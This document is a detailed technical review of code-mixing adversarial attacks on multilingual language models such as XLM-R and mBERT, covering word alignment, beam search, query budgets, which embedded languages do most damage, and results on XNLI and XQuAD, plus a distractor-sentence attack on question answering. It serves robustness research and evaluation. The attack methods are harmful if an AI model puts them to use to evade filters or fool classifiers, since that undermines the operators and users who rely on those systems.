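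Salesforce's patent on the method, *Systems and methods for code-mixing adversarial training* (2023), defines a phrase as a sequence of words with a designated meaning, such as "on top of". The standard extraction method doesn't require a phrase to be a unit of grammar or meaning, and would accept "I don't" as readily as "on top of".

Alignment also helps prevent errors like "outside the banc", where "bank" becomes the French word for "bench". PolyGloss's translation filter can't rule out such errors. A correct alignment links "banc" to "bench" and "banque" to "bank", so Bumblebee would not replace "bank" with "banc". Bumblebee can also use whatever synonym or inflected form the translator chose, such as "berge" for a riverbank or "vieille" for an old woman. But it doesn't check the links against a dictionary, so a wrong link can put a word with an unrelated meaning into the sentence.

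### When the equivalence constraint blocks a replacement

In 1980, the linguist Shana Poplack proposed the equivalence constraint, a rule that speakers switch languages only at points where the word order of both languages permits it. For example, "the red car" is "la voiture rouge" in French, with the adjective after the noun, so a speaker who follows the rule would not switch between "red" and "car", because the result would break the word order of one language or the other.

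Tan and Joty applied a narrower version. Bumblebee rejects a replacement only if both of these are true:

1. The replacement is in the same language as the previous word.
2. It would disrupt the syntax of the current phrase.

Suppose the attack is modifying "the red car" and has already replaced "the" with the French "la". It can't then replace "red" with "rouge" alone, because the previous word is French and French doesn't put this adjective before the noun. It can replace "red car" as a whole with "voiture rouge", which is in the correct French order. It can also replace "red" with the Spanish "rojo", because the previous word is French, not Spanish. If "the" is still in English, the attack can use "rouge" alone, which gives "the rouge car".

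"The rouge car" breaks Poplack's rule but not Tan and Joty's, which prevents garbled word order within a stretch of one foreign language but does little to prevent odd switches between languages. In the aircraft example, the Swahili "mahali" follows three Russian words, so the first condition isn't met and the constraint can't block it. The constraint also favours longer phrases, because a whole phrase keeps its own word order.

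Tan and Joty ran Bumblebee on XNLI-13 with and without the constraint to measure how much it weakens the attack. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent, with attack success rates calculated from the clean scores.

| Model | Accuracy with constraint | Accuracy without constraint | Success rate with constraint | Success rate without constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 11.31 | 5.22 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
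| XLM-R base | 5.08 | 1.47 | 93.3 | 98.1 |
| mBERT | 6.10 | 1.19 | 91.0 | 98.2 |
| Unicoder | 4.81 | 1.29 | 93.6 | 98.3 |

On average, the constraint lowers the success rate from 97 to 91 per cent. This is a small loss for sentences with less garbled word order, and Tan and Joty kept the constraint in their main experiments. We can't tell from this comparison why the unconstrained attack does better, because removing the constraint gives the search more candidates and also allows sentences that a human reader would find harder to follow.

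mBERT is the most accurate of the three smaller models with the constraint and the least accurate without it. It was also the least accurate under the filtered PolyGloss attack, which has no such constraint. Tan and Joty concluded that mBERT is more sensitive than the other models to disrupted syntax within a phrase. They suggested that its training text, Wikipedia, might be the reason. Wikipedia has articles on the same topics in many languages, which may have helped mBERT match the languages more precisely but also made it more dependent on normal word order. They added that the models differ in many other settings and left the question open.

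The evidence for this is weak. Without the constraint, mBERT's accuracy is only 0.10 points below Unicoder's, a difference of about five of the 5,010 test examples. The order reverses if the models are ranked by the attack's success rate, because mBERT has a lower clean accuracy. The size of the change is better evidence than the ranking. Removing the constraint divides mBERT's accuracy by about five, compared with three and a half for XLM-R base and a little under four for Unicoder. This is consistent with mBERT being especially sensitive to word order, but it doesn't show that pretraining on Wikipedia is the cause.

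### Attacking without translated training data

Bumblebee needs a translation of every test sentence, and ordinary translation models learn from large collections of translated text. Tan and Joty therefore tried an unsupervised model by Song and colleagues (2019), which had learned to translate between English and French from separate texts in each language.

They attacked XLM-R base with French as the only embedded language. Accuracy fell from 81.32 per cent on clean examples to 49.00 per cent with translations from a supervised model and 46.78 per cent with translations from an unsupervised one. The larger drop doesn't show that the unsupervised translations were better, because some of the roughly two-point difference may come from mistranslated phrases that changed the meaning and made the original label wrong.

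Tan and Joty called the experiment a proof of concept, and English and French are a favourable pair. They have similar word order, much shared vocabulary and plenty of training text. A language with little training text would be harder to translate, and probably harder to align, because SimAlign depends on how well the encoder represents the language.

### Newer aligners

*Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) reviews the main improvements on SimAlign since 2020. Dou and Neubig (2021), who developed awesome-align, showed that the same approach works better if the encoder is first trained further on translated text. WSPAlign (2023) added noisy training examples and some hand-aligned ones. BinaryAlign (2024) treated alignment as a series of yes-or-no decisions about words. Miao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned large language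 models on hand-aligned text.

Asking a language model to align the words is less effective. Wastl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini one example and asked it to list the links between words for sentences in six language pairs. They scored it by alignment error rate, which reflects both wrong and missing links and is 0 for a perfect alignment. GPT-5.4-mini did fairly well on English–French (0.185) but poorly on English–Japanese (0.628). On English–Chinese its error rate was 0.399, about twice the 0.192 that SimAlign's Argmax method achieved with mmBERT, a free encoder with 307 million parameters.

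The encoder makes a large difference. LaBSE was the best in nearly all of their tests, although it is older than the others, and it was trained explicitly on pairs of translated sentences. Used with Argmax on single sentences, it had an average error rate of 0.207, compared with 0.295 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much larger and newer model. A new version of Bumblebee could therefore keep SimAlign's method and replace XLM-R base with LaBSE. This would also make the aligner independent of the models under attack. In Tan and Joty's experiments, XLM-R base supplied the alignment vectors and was also one of the targets, so the candidates may have favoured word pairs that it already represented as similar. If so, the attack on XLM-R base was somewhat weaker than it could have been.

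A better aligner could make the attack more or less successful. It would remove wrong links, some of which probably helped the attack by changing the meaning, but it would also add correct phrases that SimAlign missed.

Wastl and colleagues were mainly interested in whole documents. SimAlign compares every word of one text with every word of the other. In a long text, the same names, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation marks recur, so it links unrelated words that are far apart. With LaBSE, the average error rate rose from 0.207 on single sentences to 0.341 on documents. With mmBERT, it exceeded 0.8 for the Japanese and the Latin–Greek documents. GPT-5.4-mini had error rates above 0.93 in all six language pairs.

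CTFAlign narrows the comparison step by step. It divides the similarity matrix into a grid of two by two blocks, averages the similarities in each block, and runs SimAlign on the averages. It keeps the linked blocks and a margin around them, discards the rest, then halves the block size and repeats until it reaches single words or word fragments. This lowered the average error rate with LaBSE from 0.341 to 0.248.

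They also tried a simpler method, MDPAlign, which assumes that corresponding words occur at about the same relative position in both documents. It worked when this was true, but on the Japanese documents, where it wasn't, MDPAlign did worse with the Qwen model than SimAlign did without any correction.

Because no collection of hand-aligned documents existed, Wastl and colleagues built their test documents from hand-aligned sentences. Their French test was a single pair of documents, so the scores for individual languages are less certain than the averages.

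SimAlign's problem with documents doesn't affect Bumblebee's published results, because most inference examples are pairs of single sentences. In the question-answering test, Tan and Joty changed only the question and left the paragraph in English. An attacker who wanted to mix languages throughout a long post or article would have to split it into sentences first, or use a method such as CTFAlign.

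### Dictionaries or alignment?

Tan and Joty recommend PolyGloss when preserving the meaning of individual words is more important, and Bumblebee when the test calls for whole phrases or no dictionary is available. In their own experiments, only Bumblebee could use Swahili and Urdu, because they lacked dictionaries for those languages. Bumblebee was also about 1.13 times as effective an attack as filtered PolyGloss on XNLI-13. Tan and Joty attributed this to its larger supply of candidates.

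In PolyGloss, both the dictionary and the translation support each replacement, an advantage over Bumblebee, which relies on the aligner alone to match phrases. The dictionary helps most for languages such as Hindi, where about a third of Match's links were wrong in the SimAlign tests. For French, the aligner is much more accurate, so the dictionary adds less protection, and its gaps exclude many valid words from the attack.

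PolyGloss is also faster. Because of the alignment step, Bumblebee took 60 to 90 minutes with only the standard fifteen languages, while PolyGloss took less than half an hour on XNLI-31. For most experiments, this difference is too small to determine which attack to use.

If a language has no translation system, an experimenter has only an unfiltered dictionary to work with. They would have to ask speakers of the language to check the sense of the replacements.

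## Choosing the languages and searching for the mixture that fools the model

Dictionaries and aligned translations supply replacements for the parts of a sentence, but an attacker still has to decide which ones to use, and there are far too many mixtures to try them all. If each of the W words in a text has T possible replacements, the text has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). A 20-word text with one replacement per word from each of 14 languages has about 3.3 × 10^23. PolyGloss and Bumblebee both use beam search, which can work by testing only a few hundred versions.

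### How the beam search works

Beam search goes through the sentence once, position by position, and keeps only a few versions at a time. The number it keeps is the beam width.

1. The program runs the target model on the clean sentence and records the loss. The clean sentence is the first version in the beam.
2. At the next position, it takes each version in the beam and inserts each candidate for that position.
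3. It runs the model on every new version and records the losses.
4. It keeps the versions with the highest losses, up to the beam width, and discards the rest.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the sentence.

With a beam width of 1, the program does a greedy search, keeping only one version at each position and never revisiting earlier choices.

A small invented example shows how greedy search can fail. The premise of an inference pair is "Dogs chase cats", the hypothesis stays fixed, and the attacker has one Spanish replacement for each word. The search can also leave a word in English. These are invented losses for all eight versions:

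| Version | Invented loss |
|---|---|
| Dogs chase cats | 0.10 |
| Dogs chase gatos | 0.30 |
| Perros chase cats | 0.40 |
| Dogs persiguen cats | 0.45 |
| Perros persiguen cats | 0.50 |
| Perros persiguen gatos | 0.60 |
| Dogs persiguen gatos | 1.50 |
| Perros chase gatos | 1.80 |

With width 1, the search first compares "Dogs chase cats" (loss 0.10) with "Perros chase cats" (0.40) and keeps the second. At the next position it moves to "Perros persiguen cats" (0.50), and at the last to "Perros persiguen gatos" (0.60). A loss of 0.60 means the model still gives the correct label a probability of 0.55, so the attack fails.

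With width 2, the search keeps both versions after the first position. At the second position, it compares four versions and keeps "Perros persiguen cats" (0.50) and "Dogs persiguen cats" (0.45). The second leads to "Dogs persiguen gatos", with a loss of 1.50. The correct label then has a probability of 0.22, so the model's answer is wrong.

A beam of width 2 still misses the most damaging version, "Perros chase gatos". The search dropped "Perros chase cats" at the second position because two other versions had slightly higher losses. A beam of width 3 would have kept it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) notes that beam search can't guarantee the best result and that poor early choices affect everything that follows.

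The example assumes that a version without the new replacement can stay in the beam. *BeamAttack* (2023), an attack that uses English synonyms, explicitly keeps the previous round's sentences as candidates alongside the new ones. Tan and Joty's published pseudocode doesn't specify whether this is allowed, but their mixtures contain many English words that would have been easy to translate, so their search probably allows it too.

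### Why PolyGloss keeps two successful sentences

A search may find several versions that fool the model. PolyGloss tracks them and returns the two with the highest and lowest loss. Both count equally when Tan and Joty calculate accuracy under attack, since the model answers both incorrectly, but they have different uses.

The lowest-loss success usually has fewer replacements, so it is closer to the original sentence and easier for a person to read and check. The highest-loss success is the stronger adversarial example, and it often has more replacements because the search keeps accepting changes after the model's answer becomes wrong.

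Tan and Joty's code returns both versions for Bumblebee as well, and in its notes they say that the highest-loss version should be more likely to fool other models. This would help an attacker who can't see the target's probabilities, who could run the search on their own model and send only the result to the target. Tan and Joty expect this advantage but did not publish a comparison of how well the two versions transfer between their four encoders.

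### The number of queries

Each time the program runs the target model on a version of the sentence, it makes one query. Tan and Joty give the number of queries as:

O(|B| |C| |L| |S|)

|B| is the beam width, |C| the number of candidates per position in each language, |L| the number of embedded languages, and |S| the length of the sentence. The O means that the cost grows in proportion to this product.

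For a sentence with 20 positions, fourteen embedded languages, one candidate per language at each position and a beam width of 1, the attack needs at most about 1 × 1 × 14 × 20 = 280 queries, plus one for the clean sentence. It needs fewer if some positions have no candidate in some languages. At 280 queries per pair, all 5,010 pairs in the XNLI test set would take about 1.4 million queries.

Many word-replacement attacks use a search that needs more queries. In each round, the beam search that Yoo and colleagues tested considers every word it hasn't yet replaced, so the number of queries grows with the square of the sentence length. Replacing all 20 words would take 14 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2,940 queries at width 1.

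Going through the sentence once takes much less computation, but the fixed order could make the search miss good combinations. Yoo and colleagues compared two searches by attacking an English BERT model on 1,000 inference pairs, using three sources of synonyms. A greedy search that could choose any word at each step succeeded on 19.8, 87.3 and 49.6 per cent of the pairs, depending on the source. A single pass through the words in random order succeeded on 18.3, 82.6 and 46.2 per cent, a loss of less than five points in each case. Reading order differs from random order, but both ignore which words matter most to the model, so PolyGloss and Bumblebee probably lose a similar amount.

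Tan and Joty used eight V100 graphics processors, a data-centre model from 2017. Bumblebee took 60 to 90 minutes on the full XNLI test set, or about one second per pair with all eight running in parallel. With a single embedded language, it finished in under ten minutes. The slow alignment step doesn't involve the target model. The number of queries matters more to someone who attacks a remote system, because the operator may charge for queries or limit them.

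Newer attacks can need far fewer queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use reinforcement learning to train an attacker on the target model's responses, and report that it reduces inference accuracy to 2 per cent within 20 queries. The attack is not designed specifically for code-mixing, and training the attacker presumably takes many more queries, so the 20 are not directly comparable with Bumblebee's 280. Someone altering thousands of sentences could spread the training queries over all of them, but for a handful of sentences the beam search may well need fewer queries in total.

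### A wider beam or more languages?

According to the formula, doubling the beam width adds as many queries as doubling the number of languages. Tan and Joty compared the two by running Bumblebee with beam widths of 1 to 3 and with one to three embedded languages, starting with Swahili, then adding French, then Spanish. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, measured against average clean accuracy in the languages involved.

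| What they increased | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width, with Swahili only | 48.52 | 48.95 | 49.67 |
| Number of embedded languages, with width 1 | 48.52 | 69.09 | 75.73 |

Tripling the beam width added about one percentage point, while tripling the number of languages added 27. Yoo and colleagues saw the same pattern with English synonyms. On inference pairs, increasing the width from 1 to 8 added between 0.3 and 3 points, but the success rate ranged from about 20 to 87 per cent depending on the source of synonyms, which also changed some of the rules for acceptable replacements. In both studies, the available replacements mattered much more than how thoroughly the program searched them.

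A second language can help the attacker in two ways. Some pairs that the model labels correctly when they are mixed with Swahili will fool it when they are mixed with French alone. Others may fool it only when Swahili and French appear together. The experiment doesn't separate these cases, so the 20-point gain from adding French is not necessarily due to three-language sentences. Salesforce AI Research similarly notes that the full attack can choose from all the available languages without having to use them all.

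The main XNLI results for both attacks use a beam width of 1, which is greedy search. This was a sensible choice because a wider beam gave only a small gain, but it means the published accuracies are not the true worst case. Tan and Joty tested wider beams only with one embedded language. With fourteen, greedy search can miss many more combinations, and the gain from a wider beam could be larger.

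### Which languages do the most damage?

Tan and Joty also ran Bumblebee on XLM-R base with 34 sets of embedded languages that real speakers might combine, such as Hindi and Urdu for Kashmir or Arabic and French for Morocco. English remained the matrix language.

Embedding more languages generally lowered accuracy under attack. Accuracy was 36 to 56 per cent with one embedded language, 24 to 44 per cent with two, and 24 to 30 per cent with three. The two sets of four languages gave 28 and 13 per cent. The choice of language also made a large difference. Accuracy was 54.33 per cent with Russian alone and 36.32 per cent with Vietnamese alone.

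Tan and Joty thought the main reason was how much text in each language the model had seen in pretraining. The table compares this amount with accuracy under attack for twelve of the nineteen single languages. Where available, it also gives XLM-R base's clean accuracy on XNLI in each language by itself, from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R. These figures come from a separately fine-tuned model, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

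| Embedded language | Pretraining text (GiB) | Clean accuracy in that language (%) | Accuracy under attack, mixed with English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 278.0 | 78.1 | 54.33 |
| Indonesian | 148.3 | – | 50.91 |
| Vietnamese | 137.3 | 76.5 | 36.32 |
| German | 66.6 | 78.7 | 55.42 |
| French | 56.8 | 79.7 | 49.00 |
| Turkish | 20.9 | 74.2 | 55.76 |
| Hindi | 20.2 | 72.4 | 48.62 |
| Urdu | 5.7 | 68.3 | 42.09 |
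| Albanian | 5.4 | – | 40.13 |
| Filipino | 3.1 | – | 36.96 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 66.5 | 38.54 |
| Afrikaans | 1.3 | – | 49.30 |

The amount of pretraining text explains part of the pattern. The languages with less than 6 GiB all score between 37 and 42 per cent, except Afrikaans, and those with more than 20 GiB all score between 48 and 57 per cent, except Vietnamese. Having too little pretraining text probably makes a language more useful to the attacker, but above about 20 GiB the amount hardly seems to matter. Turkish has less than a tenth as much text as Russian and scores slightly higher.

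Afrikaans has the least text of all nineteen languages, yet it scores about the same as French. What the model learned from Dutch, German and English may carry over to Afrikaans, which developed from Dutch, uses the same alphabet, and is fairly close to the other two. Tan and Joty suggested a broader explanation, that Afrikaans is Indo-European and the pretraining text contains a great deal of Indo-European. This fits less well, because Urdu and Albanian are also Indo-European and have four times as much text as Afrikaans, but score much lower. The high score may also be due partly to a weaker attack, because Afrikaans shares short words such as "is", "in" and "was" with English, which leaves the attacker fewer useful replacements.

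Vietnamese is harder to explain by the amount of pretraining data. It has more pretraining tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) than any language except English. XLM-R base does better on Vietnamese inference pairs than on Turkish ones, 76.5 per cent against 74.2, but under attack it scores 19 points lower with Vietnamese. A model that does well in a language won't necessarily do well when an attacker mixes that language with English.

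Tan and Joty pointed to three features of Vietnamese: it uses Latin letters, shares little vocabulary with English, and puts adjectives in a different position. Indonesian also uses Latin letters and puts adjectives after nouns, and most of its everyday vocabulary is unrelated to English. Its score is 50.91 per cent, so these features can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the low Vietnamese score may come from how the program splits the text. Vietnamese is written with spaces between syllables, so many single words look like two. For the question-answering data, Tan and Joty used word-splitting tools for Thai and Chinese and split every other language at the spaces. If they did the same with XNLI, the aligner could link an English word to half of a Vietnamese one. Their sample output suggests this happened. The hypothesis "Everything I say is true" became "Tất I say is true". The Vietnamese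 for "everything" is "tất cả", and "tất" by itself can mean "sock". Another sample contains "hy suất", apparently the first half of "hy sinh" (sacrifice) joined to the second half of "lãi suất" (interest rate). A Vietnamese reader would also have trouble with these sentences. Repeating the attack with a proper Vietnamese word splitter would show how much of the low score is due to the model.

### Do similar languages do less damage?

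Tan and Joty's second explanation was similarity between languages. Their best evidence compares two sets of four languages. Accuracy under attack was 27.74 per cent with Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish, which are Germanic like English, and 12.53 per cent with Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese. Based on the amount of pretraining text, one would expect the opposite, since the Southeast Asian languages together have more than twice as much as the Germanic ones.

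This comparison is less clear than it looks because the Southeast Asian set includes Vietnamese and Filipino, which have the two lowest scores of the nineteen languages tested singly. Either one alone lowers accuracy to about 37 per cent, so the other languages need to add only a little. If broken words explain part of the Vietnamese score, they also explain part of the score for the whole set.

The other combinations give mixed evidence. Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related, have the highest score of the nine pairs, 44.37 per cent. But Spanish, French and Italian, also closely related, score lower (26.58 per cent) than Finnish, Swedish and Russian (30.27 per cent), which come from three different branches, one of them outside the Indo-European family.

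Similarity to English may even help the attacker, because a similar word order gives Bumblebee more phrases to choose from. This could be why accuracy is lower with French and Spanish than with Turkish, which puts the verb at the end. If so, the model may score higher with Turkish because it faced fewer mixtures of Turkish and English, not necessarily because it understands them better.

The Albanian and Filipino candidates came from machine translations, and mistakes in these could also have lowered the two scores. Tan and Joty chose the combinations to represent places where people might speak those languages, so the results are useful to someone building a system for one of those places. But finding the causes would require varying one factor at a time, which they left for later work.

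### Hindi in Latin letters

In the main experiments, Hindi words stay in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. But people who mix Hindi and English online often write everything in Latin letters. Tan and Joty tested the effect of this by converting all of Bumblebee's Hindi candidates into Latin letters, with English as the matrix language and Hindi as the only embedded language.

The Latin spellings come from the Dakshina dataset, which Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020) compiled for twelve South Asian languages in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*. For each language, it includes a dictionary that matches words in the native script with Latin spellings that people actually produced. These suit the purpose better than a fixed letter-by-letter conversion, which can give spellings that nobody would use.

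The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Model | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 61.35 | 41.97 | 32 |
| XLM-R base | 48.62 | 30.01 | 38 |
| mBERT | 37.70 | 23.41 | 38 |
| Unicoder | 49.34 | 30.00 | 39 |

Changing the script removes about a third or more of each model's remaining accuracy. For XLM-R base, writing Hindi in Latin letters lowers accuracy about as much as adding Urdu as a second embedded language, which brings it down to 29.12 per cent.

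The obvious explanation is that the models saw too little Hindi in Latin letters during pretraining. Conneau and colleagues deliberately included some in XLM-R's pretraining text, but only 88 million tokens, compared with 1,715 million in Devanagari. Even this small amount doesn't seem to have helped much, since XLM-R base has the same relative fall as mBERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia, whose Hindi edition is in Devanagari.

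Latin letters also cause two problems that have little to do with practice. First, the script no longer shows which words are Hindi. The Hindi for "were", थे, is often written "the", just like the English article. Second, Hindi in Latin letters has no standard spelling. In Tan and Joty's samples, Bumblebee produced "kese" for the word meaning "how", while a bilingual volunteer wrote "kaise". If the search could choose among several spellings of each word, it had more candidates than in the Devanagari run, and some of the extra damage would come from those added candidates. Allowing only one common spelling per word would remove this advantage.

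For communities that write in one script, the main results probably understate the damage an attacker could do. They may also understate how hard ordinary messages are for the model, although this experiment tested only the worst mixtures the search could find. The evidence covers a single language pair, but Dakshina also includes Urdu, so the same test would be possible on XNLI with existing translations. Experimenters could now also use Aksharantar, a larger collection. *Beyond Specialization* (2025), which tests how well language models convert Indian languages between scripts, describes it as by far the largest public dataset of this kind.

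## Measuring the damage on inference and question answering

Tan and Joty's main result is that Bumblebee lowers the accuracy of XLM-R large on XNLI from 79.85 per cent to 8.18 per cent. The first figure comes from unaltered test pairs in all fifteen languages, and the second from English pairs into which the attack has mixed phrases from the other fourteen. This difference in test data barely affects the main result, but it matters a great deal for weaker attacks and for ordinary code-mixing.

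### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of the original examples that a model answers correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still answers correctly after the attacker has chosen a mixture for each example. The XNLI test set has 5,010 pairs, so an accuracy under attack of 8.18 per cent means that XLM-R large still labelled 410 of them correctly.

The attack success rate expresses the fall as a share of clean accuracy:

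attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

For XLM-R large, the relative drop is (79.85 − 8.18) / 79.85, or 89.76 per cent. Tan and Joty give 89.75, apparently because they truncated the figure instead of rounding it.

A success rate means little without the model's accuracy before and after the attack. A poor model whose accuracy falls from 40 per cent to 4 per cent has a success rate of 90 per cent, almost the same as that for XLM-R large.

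The next table shows Bumblebee's results on the full set of XNLI languages, with a beam width of 1. For the "random mixing" comparison, Tan and Joty picked replacements at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones, and averaged the results over five random seeds. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy, average of 15 languages | Accuracy with random mixing | Accuracy under Bumblebee | Attack success rate |
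|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 | 89.8 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 | 95.2 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 | 93.2 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 | 95.1 |

XLM-R large is the most robust of the four, which Tan and Joty attribute to its size, but it still fails on more than nine pairs in ten. All four models do slightly worse here than on XNLI-13, where XLM-R large scored 11.31 per cent, because Bumblebee can also use Swahili and Urdu.

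### Which clean score to use

A fairer baseline is the same model's accuracy on the original English sentences. Conneau and colleagues report the closest figures in the paper that introduced XLM-R, with English accuracies of 89.1 per cent for XLM-R large, 85.8 for XLM-R base and 82.1 for mBERT. Their Unicoder figure can't be used here because it is for an older version trained on only fifteen languages.

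The table below shows the damage recalculated with these English scores. The last two columns show the percentage points each model loses under random mixing.

| Model | Success rate, average clean score (%) | Success rate, English clean score (%) | Loss from random mixing, average clean score | Loss from random mixing, English clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 89.8 | 90.8 | 4.8 | 14.1 |
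| XLM-R base | 95.2 | 95.9 | 8.9 | 20.6 |
| mBERT | 93.2 | 94.6 | 6.5 | 22.9 |

Bumblebee's success rate rises by only about one point, because it leaves the models with almost no accuracy whichever starting score we use. But the apparent harm from random mixing at least doubles for every model and more than triples for mBERT. Random mixing probably lowers XLM-R large's accuracy by close to fourteen points, although the drop appears to be about five from Tan and Joty's table alone.

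These are estimates, because Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned their own copies of the models. Their averages over the fifteen languages are one or two points higher than Tan and Joty's for the XLM-R models and less than a point higher for mBERT, so their English scores are probably a little higher too. For XLM-R base, Tan and Joty report 81.32 per cent for English and French together, while the published scores average 82.75. If the difference is the same in both languages, Tan and Joty's model scored about 84.4 per cent in English, and random mixing lowered its score by about 19 points rather than 21.

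The choice of baseline also distorts comparisons between languages. Tan and Joty measured the success rate with Swahili against the model's average clean accuracy in English and Swahili, which gave 48.5 per cent. The same method gives 39.7 per cent for French. Measured against the published English score of 85.8, the rates are 55.1 per cent for Swahili and 42.9 for French, so the gap grows from about nine points to twelve. XLM-R base is less accurate in Swahili than in French before any attack, so averaging lowers the Swahili baseline more and makes the Swahili attack look less harmful than it is.

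An evaluator should report the share of correctly answered English examples that the model gets wrong after code-mixing. This is a better measure than the drop in accuracy, because mixing can accidentally correct a wrong answer. Suppose a model labels 89 of 100 English pairs correctly, and random mixing turns 18 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by only 14 points, to 75 per cent, although the model now gets 18 of the original 89 wrong. With a deliberate attack the two calculations should nearly agree, since the attack searches only for versions that make the model do worse.

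### Average harm and worst-case harm

XLM-R large still labels three in four pairs correctly under random mixing, but fewer than one in twelve under Bumblebee. Both methods choose from the same supply of replacements, so nearly all of the difference is due to Bumblebee's search.

Searching is so effective because only one of the mixtures tried has to fool the model. Suppose that each random mixture of a certain pair has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. An attacker who tests 20 independent mixtures and keeps the most damaging one succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Bumblebee's mixtures aren't independent, since each builds on the last, and for some pairs, no mixture may fool the model. But the attack can try hundreds of mixtures, and it uses the model's probabilities to guide its search.

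Under attack, XLM-R large's accuracy is about 81 points below its published English score. Random mixing accounts for about 14 of these points and the search for the other 67. For mBERT, random mixing accounts for about 23 points and the search for about 55. Models can also rank differently under the two measures, as mBERT is six points behind XLM-R base under random mixing but almost one point ahead under Bumblebee.

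Worst-case accuracy is more useful to an operator whose filter faces people trying to get around it, while average accuracy is more informative for a service whose users ordinarily mix languages. On this evidence, the average damage is moderate. Tan and Joty proposed accuracy under attack as a lower bound for ordinary mixed text. The random runs suggest that this bound is very loose, since a model can score 8 per cent in the worst case and 75 per cent on typical mixtures from the same supply.

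Random mixing still does not measure how the models handle real speech, because its mixtures are as artificial as Bumblebee's. The result also depends on how much of each sentence the program replaces.

### Bumblebee on question answering

Question answering needs different measures, because an answer can be partly right. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to the correct one. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included, and F1 combines them:

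F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Millard Sheets" and the model answers "artist Millard Sheets", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.8, while exact match is 0. The published score is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

On XQuAD, Bumblebee changes only the question, so a reader who understands the mixed question can still find the answer in the same place in the English passage. Unicoder was left out to save energy because it had behaved almost exactly like XLM-R base on XNLI.

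| Model | Clean F1 | F1 under attack | Clean exact match | Exact match under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 75.64 | 35.32 | 61.39 | 22.52 |
| XLM-R base | 68.90 | 17.95 | 53.50 | 10.33 |
| mBERT | 64.66 | 20.66 | 49.47 | 11.68 |

XLM-R large loses 53 per cent of its F1 score and 63 per cent of its exact matches. XLM-R base loses 74 and 81 per cent, and mBERT 68 and 76 per cent. As on XNLI, mBERT scores below XLM-R base before the attack and slightly above it afterwards, although the final difference in exact matches is only 16 of the 1,190 questions.

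Together, the two measures give some idea of how the model fails. On clean questions, XLM-R large's inexact answers have an average F1 of about 37, which suggests that many of them overlap with the correct phrase. Under attack this average falls to about 17, so most of the new errors are probably answers from a different part of the passage rather than the correct phrase with a word too many or too few.

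The clean scores are evidently averages over languages here too. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) fine-tuned XLM-R large on the same English training data and obtained an F1 of 88.2 in English and 79.0 on average. Measured against their English score, the attack removes 60 per cent of the model's F1 instead of 53. Their model was about three points better on average than Tan and Joty's, so the true figure is probably slightly lower, around 58 per cent.

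Bumblebee seems much less effective on XQuAD than on XNLI, where it removed 90 per cent of this model's accuracy. But there are several reasons why the two results can't be compared directly:

- F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, and accuracy does not. Exact match is closer to accuracy, but it counts an answer with one extra word as a complete failure.
- Random guessing gets about 33 per cent on XNLI. On XQuAD it would get close to nothing, because a passage contains a great many possible answers.
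- On XNLI the attack can change both sentences, which together average about 32 words in English. On XQuAD it can change only the question, which gives it fewer places to insert a replacement.
- XNLI supplies fourteen embedded languages and XQuAD only ten. Swahili and Urdu, two of the more damaging ones, are among those missing.

A fairer comparison with XQuAD would limit the attack on XNLI to the hypothesis and to the ten languages the two datasets share, though the scores would still measure different kinds of answer. The XQuAD results show that the attack also works on a task with no fixed set of labels, even when the passage is unchanged.

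### Misleading sentences in another language

Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, attacked question answering by adding a misleading sentence to the passage rather than changing the question. They attacked mBERT fine-tuned on English SQuAD and tested it on every combination of question and passage language in MLQA (English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese and Chinese).

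The program first turns the English question into a statement with a gap for the answer. For example, "When did Destiny's Child release their second album?" becomes "Destiny's Child released their second album in ___." The program then either fills the gap with a false answer or leaves the answer out, and either keeps the names in the question or swaps one for another, which gives four types of statement. Finally, it translates the statement and inserts it at a random position in the passage.

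In one case, a German question asked for an example of a programming language used to write macros. The Spanish passage listed BeanShell, Jython and JavaScript. The added English sentence gave "RCA Records" as the example, and mBERT returned that as its answer.

To create a plausible false answer, the program randomly picks another name of the same type as the model's original answer. It doesn't search for the most damaging sentence, so an attacker needs to see only the model's answers, not its probabilities.

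The table shows mBERT's F1 scores, averaged over all combinations of question and passage language. Without an added sentence, the average is 52.1.

| Added statement | In the passage's language | In the question's language | In English | In German | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, question's names kept | 24.8 | 7.5 | 17.2 | 23.2 | 29.5 |
| False answer, one name changed | 36.3 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 33.1 | 37.8 |
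| No answer, question's names kept | 39.5 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
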